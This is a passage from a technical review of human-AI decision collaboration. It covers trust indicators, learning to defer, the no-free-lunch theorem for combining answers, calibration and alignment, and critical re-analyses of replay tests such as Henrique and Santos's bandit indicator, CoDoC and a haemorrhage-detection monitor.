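An indicator can improve on always following the AI only in cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong. The earlier example of 100 cases has ten of these, so a perfect indicator would raise the number of correct answers from 80 to 90. It can't help in the ten cases where both are wrong.

### The ceiling

Real indicators sometimes pick the wrong party. Let b be the share of cases in which both parties are right, a the share in which only the AI is right, and h the share in which only the person is right. If the indicator picks the right party in a share s of each kind of disagreement, accuracy is b + s(a + h). The imperfect indicator described earlier has s = 80%, so it reaches 84 correct answers.

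Always following the AI gives b + a, so the indicator helps only if s > a ÷ (a + h). In the example, this threshold is 20 ÷ 30, or 67%. An indicator that picks the right party in 60% of disagreements would give 78 correct answers, two fewer than always following the AI.

The threshold rises as the AI improves. Suppose a new version is right in 95 cases while the person stays at 70.

| | AI right in 80 | AI right in 95 |
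|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 67 |
| Only AI right | 20 | 28 |
| Only person right | 10 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 2 |
| **Result with a perfect indicator** | 90 | 98 |
| **Result with s = 80%** | 84 | 92 |
| **Value of s needed to beat the AI alone** | 67% | 90% |

The same 80% indicator that added four correct answers now costs three. Even a perfect one would add only three.

The most an indicator can add is the AI's error rate multiplied by the share of those cases the person gets right. If the AI is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and the person is right in half of those, the maximum gain is ten cases. If the AI's errors fell to 10 in 100, the maximum gain would stay at ten only if the person were right in every case the AI still got wrong. That could happen where people have information the AI never receives, such as the findings of a physical examination. Where both work from the same scan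 or text, the maximum gain will probably shrink as the AI improves.

The ceiling also depends on how strongly the person's and the AI's errors are correlated. In the original example, the correlation is about 0.22. If the errors were uncorrelated, both would be wrong in only six cases, and a perfect indicator would reach 94 correct answers. At a correlation of 0.76, the person would be wrong whenever the AI was, so no indicator could improve on the AI alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves more generally that, above a critical correlation, no way of combining the answers beats the better party alone. It also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, across a range of forecasting benchmarks, current models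 don't meet its own conditions on error correlation. Prompting the models to make different errors from people had little effect.

People can lose even the available gain by ignoring such correlations. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines the AI's estimate with their own as if the two were independent. A parameter λ sets how much error this adds. If λ is 0.5 and there is no other information, the formulas imply that the AI alone is more accurate than the pair once its precision (one divided by the variance of its errors) is more than 1.62 times the person's. An indicator fitted to the person's and the AI's past answers could correct for the correlation.

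These limits apply to combining answers that already exist. If a person and an AI discuss a case, they might reach an answer neither had at first, so their accuracy could exceed the ceiling. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes protocols in which the two exchange feedback until they agree, but notes that it is still unclear how to guarantee that the pair will be more accurate on average than either alone.

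### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, a model either answers a case itself or passes it to a person, and is trained to make the whole system accurate. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) developed this approach from rejection learning, in which a model receives a fixed penalty each time it declines to answer. A fixed penalty assumes that the person is equally good at every case. Suppose a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. Rejection learning would teach it to pass these to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer.

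Madras and colleagues therefore replace the fixed penalty with the person's own loss. For each case, the system's loss is

(1 − d) × (model's loss) + d × (person's loss)

where d is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers. When the loss simply counts errors, the best rule is to defer if the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. This is the comparison behind an indicator of relative accuracy.

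Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train such a system with an ordinary neural network. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer, so a question with ten answers gets eleven outputs. The training loss for each case is

−log P(correct answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer)

The first term rewards the model for answering correctly, and the second rewards it for deferring when the person was right. The paper proves that minimising this loss leads to the best rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. Training requires the true answer and the person's answer for each case.

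A designer could instead train the model first and fit a deferral rule afterwards, but the model then uses capacity on cases the person could have handled. Suppose 60 cases belong to group A, where the person is always right, and 40 to group B, where the person is right half the time. The model is too simple to learn both groups, so it can be 95% accurate on one but will be 50% accurate on the other.

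| | Trained apart | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Group the model learns | A (the larger) | B |
| Model's accuracy alone | 77% | 68% |
| Best routing | Person decides A, either decides B | Person decides A, model decides B |
| **Accuracy of the system** | 80% | 98% |

Joint training can make the whole system much better, even though it makes the model worse on its own. In 200 simulations of a similar problem, Mozannar and Sontag found that their method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than training the parts separately and deferring to whichever was more confident. On a standard image-recognition task with simulated experts, the average advantage was only 1 point, but it rose to almost 8 points when they cut the training set to 2,000 images. The two approaches were about equally accurate at classifying offensive tweets.

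Joint training therefore helps mainly when data or model capacity is scarce. An indicator for a finished commercial AI can't use it, and systems such as CoDoC, which routes cases in hospitals, fit only the deferral rule. Fitting only the rule may lose little accuracy when the AI is strong.

Joint training also has drawbacks. *Who Should Predict?* (2023) proves that finding the best pair of simple linear rules, one for answering and one for deferring, is computationally hard, and that earlier methods can fail to find it. A model that has specialised in a person's weak areas may also give poor answers elsewhere, which matters if people see those answers. Relatedly, *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proves that, except in special cases, no single model can be best both at matching people's judgments on one set of cases and at being right on another.

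A deferral rule can also improve accuracy while making the system less fair. In the tweet experiment, the classifier's false-positive rate differed by 0.23 between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.03 for a simulated expert designed to be equally accurate on both. Deferring to whichever of the two was more confident widened the gap to 0.45.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

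A fixed rule for combining the person's and the AI's probabilities cannot safely replace the training. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider questions with two possible answers, where each party gives a calibrated probability and a fixed rule turns those probabilities into an answer. They prove that any such rule that never does worse than the *less accurate* party must essentially always follow the same party. A rule that follows whichever party is more confident can therefore be less accurate than either party alone.

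A small example shows how following the more confident party can fail.

| Cases | True answer | Person's probability of "yes" | AI's probability of "yes" | Person | AI | More confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | No | 75% | 33% | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 60 | Yes | 75% | 100% | Right | Right | Right |
| 10 | Yes | 100% | 33% | Right | Wrong | Right |

Both parties are calibrated. The person gives "yes" a 75% chance in 80 cases, and 60 of those are "yes". The AI gives "yes" a 33% chance in 30 cases, and ten of those are "yes". The rule gets 70 of the 90 cases right, the same as the person and ten fewer than the AI. With another 90 cases in which the person and the AI swap roles, each party alone is right in 150 of the 180 cases and the rule in only 140.

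The general proof works the same way. If a rule doesn't always follow the person, it goes against them at some pair of probabilities, and the same holds for the AI. For each such pair, Peng and colleagues construct a batch of cases in which the rule does worse than the party it goes against and no better than the other. Across the combined batches, the rule does worse than both the person and the AI.

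Calibration describes each party's average accuracy, but the rule requires their accuracy *when the other party disagrees*. In the table, the person's 75% is correct overall, but the true answer is always "no" when the AI gives 33% in the same case. Someone with past records of both parties would notice this and could get all 180 cases right. An indicator should therefore learn from cases where both parties' answers are known, which Peng and colleagues call joint information.

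The theorem has two other exceptions. First, a majority vote helps if several parties err independently and each is right more than half the time. For example, three independent judges who are each 70% accurate reach 78% together. But nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI err independently. Second, a calibrated party can always safely override the other when its probability is exactly 0% or 100%, so one party could be responsible for catching the other's obvious errors. A probability of 95% is not enough, because it may be far too high in the cases where the other party disagrees.

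The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that simple rules usually fail. It rules out majority voting as unsafe, yet the tie-breaking rule of Berger and colleagues, which amounts to a vote among two people and an AI, beat ordinary advice on all ten of their datasets. Ma and colleagues' comparison of estimated accuracies also worked well on income predictions, with no guarantee that it would work elsewhere. The theorem also covers only accuracy on two-answer questions. If the aim is a probability with a small squared error, averaging the two parties' probabilities never does worse than the worse party.

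### When calibrated confidence misleads

Many AI systems display a confidence value and leave the person to combine it with their own judgment. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a sensible person never switches from "yes" to "no" because they or the AI became more confident of "yes". They prove that, in infinitely many situations, every such person makes avoidable mistakes even though the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated.

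The proof starts from an example in which each party has three levels of confidence. The six combinations in the table are equally common. Each cell gives the chance that the true answer is "yes", with 20% and 80% as illustrative values.

| Person's confidence in "yes" | AI shows 40% | AI shows 50% | AI shows 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 20% | – | – |
| **Medium** | 20% | 80% | – |
| **High** | 80% | 20% | 80% |

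The AI is calibrated because each column averages to the number the AI shows. The person's confidence is also informative, since "yes" becomes more likely from row to row (20%, 50% and 60%). The best policy is to answer "yes" in the 80% cells and "no" in the others, which is right 80% of the time. But when the AI shows 50%, this policy means answering "yes" if the person's confidence is medium and "no" if it is high. A person who won't do that can be right at most 70% of the time.

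The AI's confidence can be calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated within each level of the person's confidence, which can easily happen when the person knows something the AI doesn't. Alignment, the condition described earlier, solves this by ruling out reversals like the one in the middle column. If violations of alignment are no larger than α, a sensible policy can come close to the best one, losing at most 2.5α in accuracy when a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

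One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means calibrating the AI's confidence separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the system would ask for the person's confidence first. If it was high, the system would show 80%, 20% and 80% in place of 40%, 50% and 80%. The person could then answer "yes" whenever the number was above 50% and be right 80% of the time. The displayed number effectively becomes a trust indicator because it takes the person's initial judgment into account.

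The evidence that alignment improves decisions is mixed. In recorded data on four tasks, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found that people with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only when identifying cities from photographs, the task with the best alignment. But the tasks differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of alignment.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran an experiment with 703 people. Participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, saw the AI's confidence, and could then change their guess. The AI was calibrated throughout, and the researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. Among people who started with the worse guess, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the better one at least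 15 percentage points more often.

This overstates what a designer could achieve, because the researchers changed what people knew and left the AI as it was. A fourth group tested the practical remedy, multicalibration, which cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12. It increased the share of better final guesses by about 2 percentage points, but the evidence for this was strong only among people whose first guess was already the better one. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger effect with more calibration data or finer levels of confidence.

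### Separating two sources of loss

The results so far concern what is possible in principle. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to measure how much of the possible gain people miss and to identify why. It starts from a contradiction that also appears in the 100-case example. The person and the AI together got 79 answers right, while the AI alone got 80, which suggests that the person should follow the AI more. But the person adopted 60% of the AI's wrong answers and rejected only 25% of its correct ones, which suggests that the person should follow it less.

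Their framework compares four scores:

- The **baseline** is the score of the better party alone.
- The **benchmark** is the best score anyone could get by choosing between the two answers, using all the information available at the time.
- The **constrained benchmark** is the best score for someone who follows the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person does, but picks the best cases in which to do so.
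- The **observed score** is what the person and the AI actually achieve.

The benchmark minus the baseline is the possible gain. Two losses, each divided by this gain, explain the shortfall:

- reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ possible gain
- discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − observed score) ÷ possible gain

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The table gives both losses for the 100-case example under two alternative assumptions: the available information identifies the right party every time, or it is only as good as the 80% indicator.

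| | Perfect information | Information as good as the 80% indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 80 |
| Benchmark | 90 | 84 |
| Constrained benchmark (follows the AI in 21 of 30) | 89 | 83 |
| Observed score | 79 | 79 |
| **Reliance loss** | 10% | 25% |
| **Discrimination loss** | 100% | 100% |

The person follows the AI about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases, which resolves the contradiction. A general instruction to trust the AI more or less would recover at most one correct answer, whereas an indicator that helped the person recognize when to follow it could recover four or ten.

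Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it too often, but this caused little of the loss, most of which came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the baseline because the AI was so much better than the people. No explanation or indicator could have helped a person and the AI together beat the AI alone by much. A designer could run this calculation before building an indicator and abandon the project if the possible gain is small.

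The benchmark is the weak point of this approach. To calculate it, researchers need the person's initial answers, the AI's answers, the outcomes, and an estimate of what someone could have inferred from each case. When every case is a different text, treating each as unique makes the benchmark too high, because this effectively assumes that the outcome was known in advance. Grouping similar cases avoids this problem but discards information, which makes the benchmark too low. Guo and colleagues used the high version for their main results and report that the low version supports the same conclusions. Some of the measured discrimination loss may still be unavoidable.

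### When the AI learns from decisions it has influenced

All these calculations treat the AI and the person as fixed, but a company may retrain its AI on decisions that people made with the help of an earlier version. *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) analyses what happens when a company does this repeatedly without knowing the true answers.

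The analysis centers on a curve that relates the quality of the AI's recommendations to the quality of the decisions people make with them. When people improve on the recommendations, the next version of the AI learns from those better decisions and improves too, but when people make the results worse, each version is worse than the last. In both cases the process continues until the decisions and the recommendations are equal in quality. The company can't tell from its own data whether this stable point is good or bad, because either way the AI's recommendations match its users' decisions.

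Sühr and colleagues estimated part of this curve with 1,408 online participants. Participants had to pack the most valuable combination of 18 items within a weight limit, a problem whose best solution the researchers could compute. They reached 89% of the best possible value when the AI's recommendations were worth 72%, and about 93% when the recommendations were worth 92%. The second improvement on the AI was not statistically significant, so repeated retraining would settle at about 92%, compared with 91% for people who received no recommendations.

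Participants could see the value of both their own solution and the AI's, but sometimes submitted the worse one. If they had always submitted the better one, the stable point would have been higher. Larger bonuses had no detectable effect on performance, although the researchers tested them only without AI recommendations. The estimate also assumes that each new model perfectly reproduces the decisions it learns from, and the models in the experiment had learned from optimal solutions. Doctors can't check the value of a diagnosis as easily as participants could check that of a packed bag, so their curve could look different.

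The same problem can affect an indicator. In the 100-case example, the person's final answer matches the AI's in 91 cases, although the AI is right in only 80. An indicator that treated final answers as the truth would therefore estimate the AI's accuracy at 91%. If people then followed the AI more often, the AI would look even more accurate in the next round of data. Using outcomes that don't depend on the person's decision, such as laboratory results, prevents this feedback. Where such outcomes are expensive to obtain, a company could have independent experts check a random sample of cases.

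### When users learn from one another

Users can also influence each other. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. They update their trust after each task. Verifying shows them how good the answer was, while accepting it unchecked gives them a weaker and overly optimistic signal.

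Sharing experiences made people's trust more similar without changing the average. Suppose three colleagues put the AI's accuracy at 50%, 70% and 90%, and each moves halfway towards the group's average. Their estimates become 60%, 70% and 80%, and the average is still 70%. In the simulation, overall over-reliance was almost the same whether or not a few people had many more connections than everyone else. These well-connected people affected it only when they passed on their opinions directly and were unusually trusting or careful.

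Seeing colleagues accept answers unchecked, which Biswas assumed makes unchecked use more attractive, had a much larger effect. As this influence grew from zero to its highest setting, the share of tasks on which people verified the answer fell from 29% to 0.2%. Over-reliance, measured as the severity of errors accepted unchecked, averaged over all tasks, rose from 0.30 to 0.52. A simplified version of the model predicts a sudden collapse under some conditions, but the change in the full simulation was gradual, which would make it harder to notice in a real workplace.

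Biswas then tested three remedies with the influence at half its highest setting, where people verified 4% of answers. Making colleagues' verification visible raised that share to 100%, weakening the influence of unchecked use raised it to 17%, and making verification easier raised it to 12%. None of these numbers come from real users, and the ranking partly reflects the settings, since visible verification had over three times as much influence per colleague as unchecked use.

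If the mechanism is real, showing advice to one person can change how colleagues decide, so the benefit estimated by a trial that randomises advice within a team will mix the direct effect of the advice with the effect of copying. Randomising whole teams would avoid this but would require many more participants.

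## Tests on recorded decisions

The easiest way to evaluate an indicator is a replay test, which runs it on decisions people have already made and compares its outputs with the known outcomes. This can show whether the information available before a decision is enough to tell who is right, the person or the AI, but not whether people would use the indicator well, because the people making those decisions never saw it.

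### Henrique and Santos's indicator

Henrique and Santos designed an indicator in which a contextual bandit uses the augmented context (the case features and the opinions of the person, the AI and the team) to pick an answer. An opinion counts as trustworthy if it matches that answer. The indicator requires no information about the AI beyond its answers.

If the person answers "yes", the AI answers "no" and the bandit picks "no", the verdict is to trust the AI. If both answer "yes" and the bandit picks "no", the verdict is to trust neither. The indicator therefore makes a third decision, using the other two answers as input, and it can be right when both are wrong. The ceiling in the previous section assumes a choice between two existing answers, so it doesn't apply to the indicator.

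Henrique and Santos tried three bandits: LinUCB, a decision tree, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 15 units. A bandit learns from each case in turn, so its results can depend on the order of the cases. They therefore ran each bandit 100 times on shuffled data and averaged the rewards.

The data came from three earlier sets of experiments.

- **Speed dating.** Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked online workers whether a participant in a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. The workers read 22 facts about the pair, answered, saw an AI's prediction and answered again. A right answer earns 1 point.
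- **Defendants.** Noti and Chen's participants estimated the risk that a released defendant would violate the terms of release, in steps of ten percentage points. The reward is 100 minus the distance between the estimate and the truth, which is either 0% or 100%.
- **Endoscopy.** Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, had 21 endoscopists judge from video whether 504 bowel lesions were adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A right diagnosis earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1.

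The table converts the published totals to the share of right answers or, for defendants, to the average reward out of 100. Ranges cover the different groups within an experiment.

| Data | AI alone | Team | LinUCB | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating, experiment 1 | 70% | 63–64% | **94.3–96.5%** | 40% | 78–81% |
| Speed dating, experiment 2 | 57% | 61–63% | **94.5–96.3%** | 40% | 75–80% |
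| Speed dating, experiment 3 | 77% | 66–68% | **98.5–99.6%** | 36% | 79–84% |
| Defendants | 59–60 | 54–58 | 63–66 | **64–68** | 50–55 |
| Endoscopy | 86.6% | 84.7% | 90.0% | 75.4% | **95.6%** |

The best bandit for each data source beat both the AI and the team, but other bandits could do very badly. The tree scored 40% on yes-or-no questions, which is worse than chance. The neural network scored about 50 in two of the three defendant groups, the same as answering "50%" every time.

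The paper doesn't state the baseline for its headline improvement of 10% to 38%. In its main results, the best bandit earned 7% to 38% more than the AI alone and 14% to 51% more than the team. The headline range therefore seems to use the AI alone as the baseline and omit the lowest figure, 7%. The AI alone is the stricter baseline because it did better than the team in all the main results.

These recalculations and the checks below are not in the paper. They combine its reward tables with what the original researchers wrote about their experiments.

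### The trust calibration distance

Henrique and Santos also propose a measure, the trust calibration distance T:

T = (total reward with the best possible opinions) − (total reward obtained)

In bandit research, this is called the cumulative regret. In the first speed-dating experiment, T was 863, 1,215 and 1,186 for the teams in the three groups. With LinUCB's answers, T fell to about 137, 120 and 143.

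They interpret T as the reward lost because trust was miscalibrated, but T also includes other losses. In the earlier 100-case example, the pair got 79 answers right, so T is 21. Eleven of those losses came from following the wrong party. In the other ten cases both parties were wrong, so even someone who followed the right party in every disagreement would have a T of 10.

The problem is worse for risk estimates. If a person says 30%, the AI says 40% and the defendant complies, the better estimate is still off by 30 points, and T counts all 30 as miscalibrated trust.

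When each right answer earns one point, T equals the number of wrong answers. T falls if the AI becomes more accurate and people treat it exactly as before, although the paper describes T as independent of how well each party performs. T also grows with the number of cases. It was 41% higher for the team in the second speed-dating group than for the team in the first, yet both teams were right about 64% of the time. The over-reliance and under-reliance rates defined earlier avoid these problems.

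### Speed dating: the same 30 questions

Everyone in Lu and Yin's first two experiments answered the same 30 questions. The smallest group in the first experiment had 80 people, so that group's records contain 2,400 decisions but only 30 different cases, each repeated 80 times. Once the data are shuffled, a case has usually appeared many times before, and the bandit has already received a reward for its answer.

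A lookup table that starts with a guess for each question and stores the right answer after the question first appears would make about 15 errors in 2,400 decisions, an accuracy of 99.4%. It would need no information about the AI or the person. LinUCB's accuracy for this group was lower, at 94.3%.

LinUCB doesn't store past cases, but it can behave as if it did. It fits one coefficient for each item in the context, which here consists of 22 features and three opinions. A linear formula with 25 coefficients can generally reproduce any pattern of outcomes on 22 distinct cases, but not on 30. LinUCB reached 98.5% to 99.6% in the third experiment, where each group had only 22 questions.

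Memorisation could therefore explain the whole result, although the tables aren't enough to confirm this. A fair test would keep some questions out of the learning phase and score the indicator only on those. The paper's significance tests compare the team with 100 reorderings of the same records, so they can show that the order of the cases hardly matters, but not that the indicator would work on a new case.

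The comparison with people is also uneven, because the bandit received a reward after every decision, whereas participants never learned whether any particular answer was right. Lu and Yin also did not use a real AI. They set the predictions by hand to produce chosen levels of accuracy and agreement with people, so any pattern in the errors comes from the experimental design.

One of the baselines also looks wrong. Henrique and Santos give the AI's accuracy as 56.7% in all four groups of the second experiment and call it remarkable that the team always did better. But Lu and Yin made the AI right on 80% of the first 20 questions in two of those groups and on 50% in the other two. It was right on seven of the last ten in every group, so its accuracy in the 80% groups should be 23 of 30, or 76.7%, well above the team's 61% to 63%.

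The decision tree probably answered "no" to every question. In the first two experiments, the true answer was "no" for eight of the first 20 questions. If it was also "no" for four of the last ten, answering "no" every time would get 12 of 30 right, or 40%, which is exactly the tree's score. The third experiment kept the same last ten questions but put 12 others before them, four with the answer "no". Answering "no" every time would then get 8 of 22 right, or 36.4%, which also matches the tree's score. The tree also scored the same in all 100 shuffles, as it would if it always gave the same answer.

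Answering "yes" every time would have given 60% and 63.6%. A tree that starts with "no" and never explores may not discover this.

### Defendants: a reward that favours extreme answers

The tree scored highest on Noti and Chen's data, but probably by once more giving the same estimate for every case. Its totals for the three groups were 744,700, 263,800 and 252,800, again with no variation between shuffles. An estimate of 0% risk earns 100 points if the defendant complies and nothing otherwise, so a tree that always gave that estimate would always score a multiple of 100. It would earn these totals if defendants complied in 67.7%, 65.4% and 64.2% of the cases, respectively.

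Such a rule can beat a good risk assessment because of how the reward works. If a defendant has probability p of violating the terms and the estimate is v, the expected reward is

100 × [(1 − p)(1 − v) + p × v]

Suppose p is 30%. An estimate of 30% earns 58 points on average, while an estimate of 0% earns 70. The best answer is 0% when p is below one half and 100% when it is above, so the reward penalises anyone who truthfully reports a moderate risk. The AI and the participants mostly gave moderate estimates. The tree's entire advantage over them could come from exploiting the reward without using any information about the cases.

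A squared penalty would remove this incentive, because the honest estimate would then have the best expected score. A replay test should also report the score of the best constant answer, since an indicator that can't beat it hasn't learned when trust is warranted.

### Endoscopy: the most promising result

The endoscopy result is harder to dismiss. The reward is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, so accuracy is (1 + reward ÷ cases) ÷ 2. The neural network scored 7,858 points in 8,619 cases, an accuracy of 95.6%, compared with 86.6% for the AI. That would be about two-thirds fewer errors.

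Lesions also recur in these data. Each of the 21 endoscopists judged all 504 lesions, for a total of 10,584 judgments, and each lesion appears about 17 times on average in the 8,619 judgments used in the replay. The lesions should be harder to memorise than the dating questions, however, because the paper describes its 11 features as confidence levels, expertise and beliefs about the diagnosis, none of which identifies a lesion directly.

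But if the features are only what this description suggests, the indicator's average of 95.6% is surprisingly high. Reverberi and colleagues report that when endoscopists considered the AI's confidence very high, the AI was right 90.9% of the time. When the endoscopists felt very confident in their own final diagnoses, they were right 88.2% of the time. The indicator's average is higher than both figures, even though it includes the doubtful cases.

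If the endoscopists' errors and the AI's were independent, the earlier formula for choosing between two parties implies that an indicator would have to pick the right party in about 94% of disagreements to reach 95.6%. If the two tend to fail on the same lesions, the indicator would have to pick correctly even more often, or overrule both.

The answer may have leaked into the context. The variables in the original study include markers of whether the endoscopist and the AI were right. A marker showing that the AI was wrong when it said "adenoma" reveals the diagnosis. Henrique and Santos don't list their 11 features, so readers can't tell whether these markers were among them. Publishing the list and testing on lesions the bandit had never seen would settle the question. LinUCB's 90.0% on the same data is a more believable improvement, but the same leak could have affected it.

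Reverberi and colleagues conclude from the original experiment that endoscopists with AI support outperformed both unaided endoscopists and the AI alone. The endoscopists' accuracy was 80.2% with support and 76.8% without it. The comparison with the AI alone depends on how its unclear outputs are counted. The AI's accuracy was 72.9% if they count as errors, but 84.9% if they are left out. In the subset used for the replay, the AI was more accurate than the endoscopists with AI support.

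In all three datasets, the augmented context also includes the team's final answer, so the results don't show how well the indicator would perform with only the initial answer. Henrique and Santos say that they evaluated the indicator, not teams making decisions in real time, and that studies with people are needed to determine how to present it. Their method may work, but the published results don't establish that the indicator can identify when an AI deserves trust.

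### CoDoC: choosing between an AI and clinicians

Replay tests in medicine have used stricter methods. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) trained and tested their system, CoDoC, on separate cases. CoDoC uses only the AI's confidence that a patient has the disease to choose between accepting the AI's answer and deferring to clinicians who decide without AI.

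To train CoDoC, a hospital needs the AI's confidence, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. The hospital also chooses how to weigh sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the system catches) against specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). CoDoC then estimates, for every level of AI confidence, whether deferring to the clinicians would improve the weighted total.

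Suppose the AI labels every case in a certain confidence range as cancer. If clinicians took over those cases, they would miss 0.5% of all cancers in the population but clear false alarms for 2.5% of all healthy women. Deferring to clinicians therefore lowers sensitivity by 0.5 points and raises specificity by 2.5 points. CoDoC should defer unless the hospital values a point of sensitivity more than five times as much as a point of specificity.

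With few past cases, many cut-offs fit the data equally well. CoDoC therefore smooths the distributions of AI confidence before comparing them. The smoothing made almost no difference on large datasets but helped on the smallest, which had only 26 cancers for tuning.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain two readers normally examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC on two American datasets, one of them from a centre whose patients were not in the AI's training data. Each table cell gives sensitivity, then specificity, and "or" separates the results for two settings of CoDoC.

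| Setting | Clinicians | AI alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, deferring to one reader | 62.7% / 92.8% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 72.6% / 91.8% or 64.4% / 96.5% |
| England, deferring to double reading | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 95.1% or 68.3% / 96.9% |
| US centre new to the AI | 50.0% / 88.0% | 48.3% / 86.3% | 56.9% / 87.5% or 50.0% / 91.2% |
| NYU Langone Health | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |

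The comparison with double reading matters most because double reading is the standard of care. At its higher-specificity setting, CoDoC found about as many cancers as double reading and raised about 200 fewer false alarms. The paper's abstract gives the reduction in false positives as 25%, although the specificities in the table imply about 21%. Human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman.

Other comparisons are less convincing. The paper counts a result as "non-inferior" if it is no more than five percentage points worse, which would allow 20 extra missed cancers in the English data. CoDoC with a single reader missed about 13 more cancers than double reading (64.4% sensitivity against 67.6% for double reading), though the paper describes it as more accurate, with only 0.15 human readings per woman. The NYU result is based on about 30 cancers, so each one changes sensitivity by more than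 three percentage points.

CoDoC's only information about the patient came through the AI's confidence. It still deferred more often for women over 70, a group in which the AI was much less specific than the readers. This recovered much of the lost specificity but didn't make CoDoC better than the readers for these women.

### When there is nothing to gain

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. The data came from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh. For three of the systems, CoDoC raised specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. This required a radiologist to read roughly one in three or four X-rays.

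CoDoC didn't improve the two best systems, and the researchers checked whether any rule based on the AI's confidence could have. They let the rule defer in up to ten separate ranges of confidence and trained it on the test cases themselves. This would normally invalidate the results, but here it gives an upper limit on how well such a rule could perform. That limit was barely above the AI's own performance.

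These results show the ceiling from the previous section in real data. All five systems were better than the radiologists, and for the two strongest, the AI's confidence gave almost no indication of when a radiologist would do better. An indicator that also used the image or the patient's history might have identified some of those cases. A hospital could run the same check before paying for any deferral system if it has records of its clinicians' unaided opinions.

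*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies the idea to staging liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Radiologists were better than the deep learning model at recognising cirrhosis but worse at recognising early fibrosis. A decision model that combined the two reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

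### A monitor for brain-haemorrhage software

The monitor in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* consists of five neural networks trained to do the same job as the AI. The more of them that agree with the AI's answer, the more a radiologist should trust that answer. Unlike CoDoC, the monitor doesn't need the AI's confidence.

The researchers tested the monitor on 2,919 head scans analyzed by commercial software that the US regulator had cleared. The software was wrong on 592 of them.

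| | AI right | AI wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All five networks agreed with the AI** | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| **At least one disagreed** | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

Disagreement is clearly informative, since errors were four times as common when at least one network disagreed with the AI. But the monitor fails to flag some of the AI's errors. The paper's counts also imply that the AI missed 532 of the 1,315 haemorrhages, and that all five networks agreed with it in 117 of those cases. In those 117 cases, a radiologist who was reassured by full agreement would have had less reason to look again.

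Haemorrhage size had the most influence on whether the networks agreed with the AI. Large haemorrhages are presumably easy for radiologists too, so the monitor may rate the AI as most reliable in the cases where radiologists least need that information.

The monitor's usefulness also depends on how common haemorrhages are. They were present in 45% of the test scans but only about 17% of scans at the researchers' hospital. The researchers therefore resampled the data to simulate rates of 30%, 15% and 5%. They flagged a "no haemorrhage" answer as doubtful only when all five networks disagreed with it. These flags led to about one unnecessary review per corrected error at a rate of 15%, but three or four at 5%, because the AI's negative answers were already 98% accurate at that rate. Flags on positive answers remained worthwhile at every rate.

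These figures assume that radiologists correct every error the monitor flags. If they corrected only half, the benefit would halve but the number of unnecessary reviews would stay the same. At a rate of 15%, there would then be two unnecessary reviews per corrected error. The cut-offs may also look better than they are, because the researchers chose them after examining the AI's accuracy at each level of agreement, apparently on the same scans.

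The monitor's networks learned from 18,370 labelled scans, and performance improved with more scans up to about 10,000. CoDoC needs far fewer cases because it learns only which values of an existing score should not be trusted.

### What happens when people respond

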